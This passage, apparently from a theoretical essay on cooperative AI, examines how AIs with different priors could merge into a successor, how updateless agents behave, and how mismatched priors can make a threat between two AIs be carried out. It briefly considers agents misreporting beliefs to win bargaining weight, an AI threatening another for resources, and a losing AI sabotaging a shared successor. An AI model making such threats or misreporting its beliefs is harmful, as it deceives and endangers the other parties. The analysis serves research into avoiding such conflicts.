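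Dai has suggested that *updateless* agents might escape Critch's result. An updateless agent uses its original prior to choose a whole policy, including what to do after each possible observation, and then follows it without re-evaluating it as observations come in. An updateless Bob wouldn't want to renegotiate after a hundred tosses, because he would still judge the policy by the prior that led him to accept it.

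This would remove the regret but not the bets. Two updateless agents with different priors value policies differently, so both can still gain from a successor that favours whoever turns out to have predicted better. The difference lies mainly in how one describes the successor. In the second step of Critch's derivation, the successor maximises a weighted sum over whole policies, with fixed weights. The weights seem to change only when one works out what the policy requires after a particular observation. An updateless successor can keep maximising the original sum, so two updateless agents can merge into another updateless agent. Dai hoped for a way of making decisions that has this property, just as theorists already look for ones that an agent wouldn't want to replace by modifying itself. He had not studied the question closely, and he set aside uncertainty about mathematical facts, as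 Critch's theorem also does.

Critch's theorem assumes that each party's beliefs are common knowledge, and that neither party wants to revise its own after learning the other's. Critch leaves for later work the worry that parties might misreport their beliefs, or exaggerate how well they could do alone, to get a larger weight. Full transparency supplies the common knowledge and lets Ann and Bob detect false claims, because they can check each other's records. It may also weaken their bargaining positions, since Critch suggests that a party with useful private evidence could trade it for more weight.

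But transparency doesn't determine the starting weights. A successor that ignores Bob completely is Pareto optimal too. Bob will accept only weights that leave him at least as well off as he would be alone. In the example of the safe, that means at least 2.7 units, and the two must still bargain over anything above that.

### Threats between AIs that stay apart

Different priors can do damage even if the AIs never merge. Suppose two developers separately build two AIs, Ann and Bob, and Ann threatens to do something terrible unless Bob hands over some resources. Ann may have bound herself to carry out the threat, or she may be bluffing. Bob would lose 10 units by giving in and 100 if she carried out the threat. He should give in if he thinks the chance that she is bound is above 10 percent.

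If Ann can bind herself, she will do so only if she expects Bob to give in. Suppose she thinks a reasonable prior for her being able to bind herself is 20 percent and assumes Bob agrees, but his prior is actually 5 percent. Ann binds herself and makes the threat, Bob refuses, and Ann carries it out, which is bad for both. Bob would have given in if they had shared a prior of 20 percent, and if they had shared one of 5 percent, Ann would have known he would refuse and wouldn't have bound herself.

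This is an example of the *prior selection problem*, which arises because AIs from different developers won't have a common prior by default. One proposal is for the developers to coordinate so that their systems form the same probabilities from the same public evidence. This wouldn't require an agent to change its beliefs without a reason, because the developers would choose the prior before the agents existed. There may also be many reasonable priors for a system whose beliefs are a complicated property of a neural network.

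Full coordination may be unrealistic, and developers who could manage it might build one AI together instead. A more modest version covers only dangerous encounters. Averaging the AIs' reported probabilities wouldn't work well, because Bob would have a reason to understate his probability that Ann is bound. The developers could instead agree on a way to score probabilities against the shared record, and have both AIs use whichever probability scores best. If the score is squared error and 2 out of 40 earlier threats came from agents that had really bound themselves, both AIs would use 5 percent.

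This procedure needs relevant records, and the developers would have to agree on which earlier cases are similar enough to count. Their interests also conflict. With a shared prior of 20 percent, nobody carries out a threat, but Bob pays Ann 10 units. The developer of an AI likely to make threats would prefer a scoring method that leads to a high prior, while the developer of its likely victim would prefer a low one.

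Fully transparent AIs wouldn't need a common prior here. Bob could look inside Ann and see whether she had bound herself, which would settle the question for both of them. Even if he couldn't, Ann would do better if she could read Bob's prior. She would see that it was 5 percent, predict that he would refuse, and not bind herself. The disaster happened because Ann was wrong about what Bob believed, and two AIs can avoid that mistake while keeping different priors.

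### Which mergers different priors block

Ann and Bob therefore have at least three options at the safe:

| Arrangement | What happens at the safe | What each AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | Each tries its own combination | 2.7 |
| Successor with one averaged prior | No tries | 2 |
| Successor with both priors and moving weights | One try, then the other if the first fails | 3.6 |

The difference in priors is an obstacle only to the second arrangement. Ann and Bob would each lose 0.7 units by accepting the averaged prior, but they should still accept it if each gained more than that from merging, for example because they no longer had to guard against each other. They could also avoid the loss by keeping one dollar each and merging everything else, or by waiting to merge until they had tried the lock. These solutions work for a single dispute, but they would be much less useful if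 the AIs disagreed about most of what the successor would have to decide.

The third arrangement requires both AIs to trust the successor to keep to the policy after one of them has lost a bet. If the loser can take back its resources or threaten to sabotage the successor, the AIs may have to settle for smaller bets or none. In that case, the lack of a binding agreement blocks the merger, although two AIs with the same prior would have had no bets to enforce.

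Ann and Bob might also merge their goals but still decide separately, each with its own prior. Suppose they now care only about the total value of the safe's contents and their unspent dollars. By Ann's beliefs, trying only her combination is worth 2.7 + 2 = 4.7 units, and trying both is worth 2.7. She now wants to stop Bob from wasting his dollar, and he wants to stop her from wasting hers. Neither minded how the other used its money when their goals were different.

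The online post *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?* describes a similar problem among specialists. People who share a goal may divide up the work and learn such different things that they can no longer follow each other's reasoning. They may then disagree about where one field ends and another begins, as when a decision theorist claims to know something about the future of AI that machine learning researchers dismiss. Each side might be tempted to impose its view, even though both are acting in good faith. Full transparency would let the specialists share what they know, but Ann and Bob have already done that, and each still wants to stop the other from trying the lock.
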